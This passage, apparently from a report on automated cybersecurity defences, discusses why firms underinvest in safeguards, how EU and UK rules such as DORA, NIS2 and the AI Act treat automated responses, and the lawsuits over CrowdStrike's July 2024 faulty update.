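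The remedy depends on which problem the firms have. In the airline example, one airline's credible promise to screen would persuade the other to follow, and so would a fine of just over 5. An industry association could also refuse to exchange bags with airlines that do not screen. Similarly, a threat-sharing group could refuse subscribers that block every listed address without checking them first. In the table of two firms, a promise would not be enough, because each firm gains by acting at once even if the other checks.

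Making firms pay for the harm they cause would work in both cases if courts could establish the cause cheaply, but Kunreuther and Heal doubt that they could. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, experts took many months to identify the bag that had contained it. A firm whose website disappears because of a blocklist entry may have even less evidence. Insurance does not solve this either, because each insurer normally covers its own client's loss no matter who caused it. A single insurer that covered both firms would have reason to require safeguards from both. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion. In their model, firms underinvest in prevention in proportion to the danger they pose to others, and a compulsory minimum closes the gap.

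### What the rules require

European financial law comes closest to regulating automated responses. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, includes automatic isolation of affected systems among the protections a firm may use. It also requires firms to design their network connections so that they can cut them instantly to limit the spread of an attack or fault. DORA sets no rule for the harm that the disconnection itself may do, for example if 300 banks cut off the same payments company within minutes.

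DORA also requires firms to record, test, approve and verify changes to their software and security settings. This clearly covers a firewall rule that a bank writes itself. The Act does not specify whether a bank may approve a vendor's frequent content updates as a group or must consider each one. The bank's board keeps ultimate responsibility for technology risk, even when the bank outsources a service.

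European supervisors can inspect and make recommendations to technology providers they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 providers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. It did not include CrowdStrike or Cloudflare.

The NIS2 directive covers other important sectors, such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. EU member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law. It gives organisations a legal duty to limit the effect of incidents on their customers and on other services. Organisations must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The definition of an incident does not require an attacker, so a mistaken isolation that stops an essential service could qualify. NIS2 encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks, but does not specify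 which responses need a person's approval.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). However, its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, so this duty does not cover many automated defences. Awareness may also be a weak remedy, since Bono told analysts how often the agent was wrong and they still missed nearly half of the attacks it had passed.

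Britain's regime for critical third parties lets financial regulators set rules directly for outside providers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The rules, in force since January 2025, cover how a provider manages changes and incidents, so they would apply to a faulty security update. But they bind only providers that the Treasury has designated. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any.

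In July 2024, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities announced that they were setting up a framework that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had proposed for coordinating public authorities in a cyber crisis. The ESRB had also warned that existing tools for financial crises depend on working computer systems. The framework can help authorities once a crisis is under way, but automated defences at hundreds of banks could finish responding before officials held their first call.

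International principles are even less specific. Yazdinejad and colleagues found that the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's AI recommendation set out values such as accountability and transparency but don't define limits for defences that act in milliseconds. The UN's norms for cyberspace cover how states behave, but private companies operate most of these systems.

### Lawsuits over the CrowdStrike outage

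The litigation over CrowdStrike's July 2024 update tests who pays when an automatic security update does harm. Delta Air Lines sued the company in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. In May 2025 the judge allowed claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed, finding only that Delta's allegations could support those claims if proved.

The trespass claim depends on whether Delta authorised the update. Delta says it had switched off automatic updates and never agreed to the one that crashed its computers. Since customers could not delay detection content at the time, the court may have to consider whether buying the product amounted to consent to every later content update. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits what it owes Delta to a small fraction of the claimed loss. Such limits, if enforced, weaken the incentive that liability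 is supposed to create, though they sometimes do not apply in cases of gross negligence.

People without a contract have had less success. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by airline passengers, ruling that federal airline law overrode it. In January 2026 a claim by CrowdStrike's shareholders that the company had misled them about its testing also failed at an early stage.

A new EU directive on product liability will soon give European consumers another way to claim compensation. It treats software as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because a faulty security update disabled a hospital's equipment could claim against the software's maker without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. Individuals can claim under the directive for injury,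 damaged property and lost data, but companies cannot claim for lost revenue, which made up much of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage.
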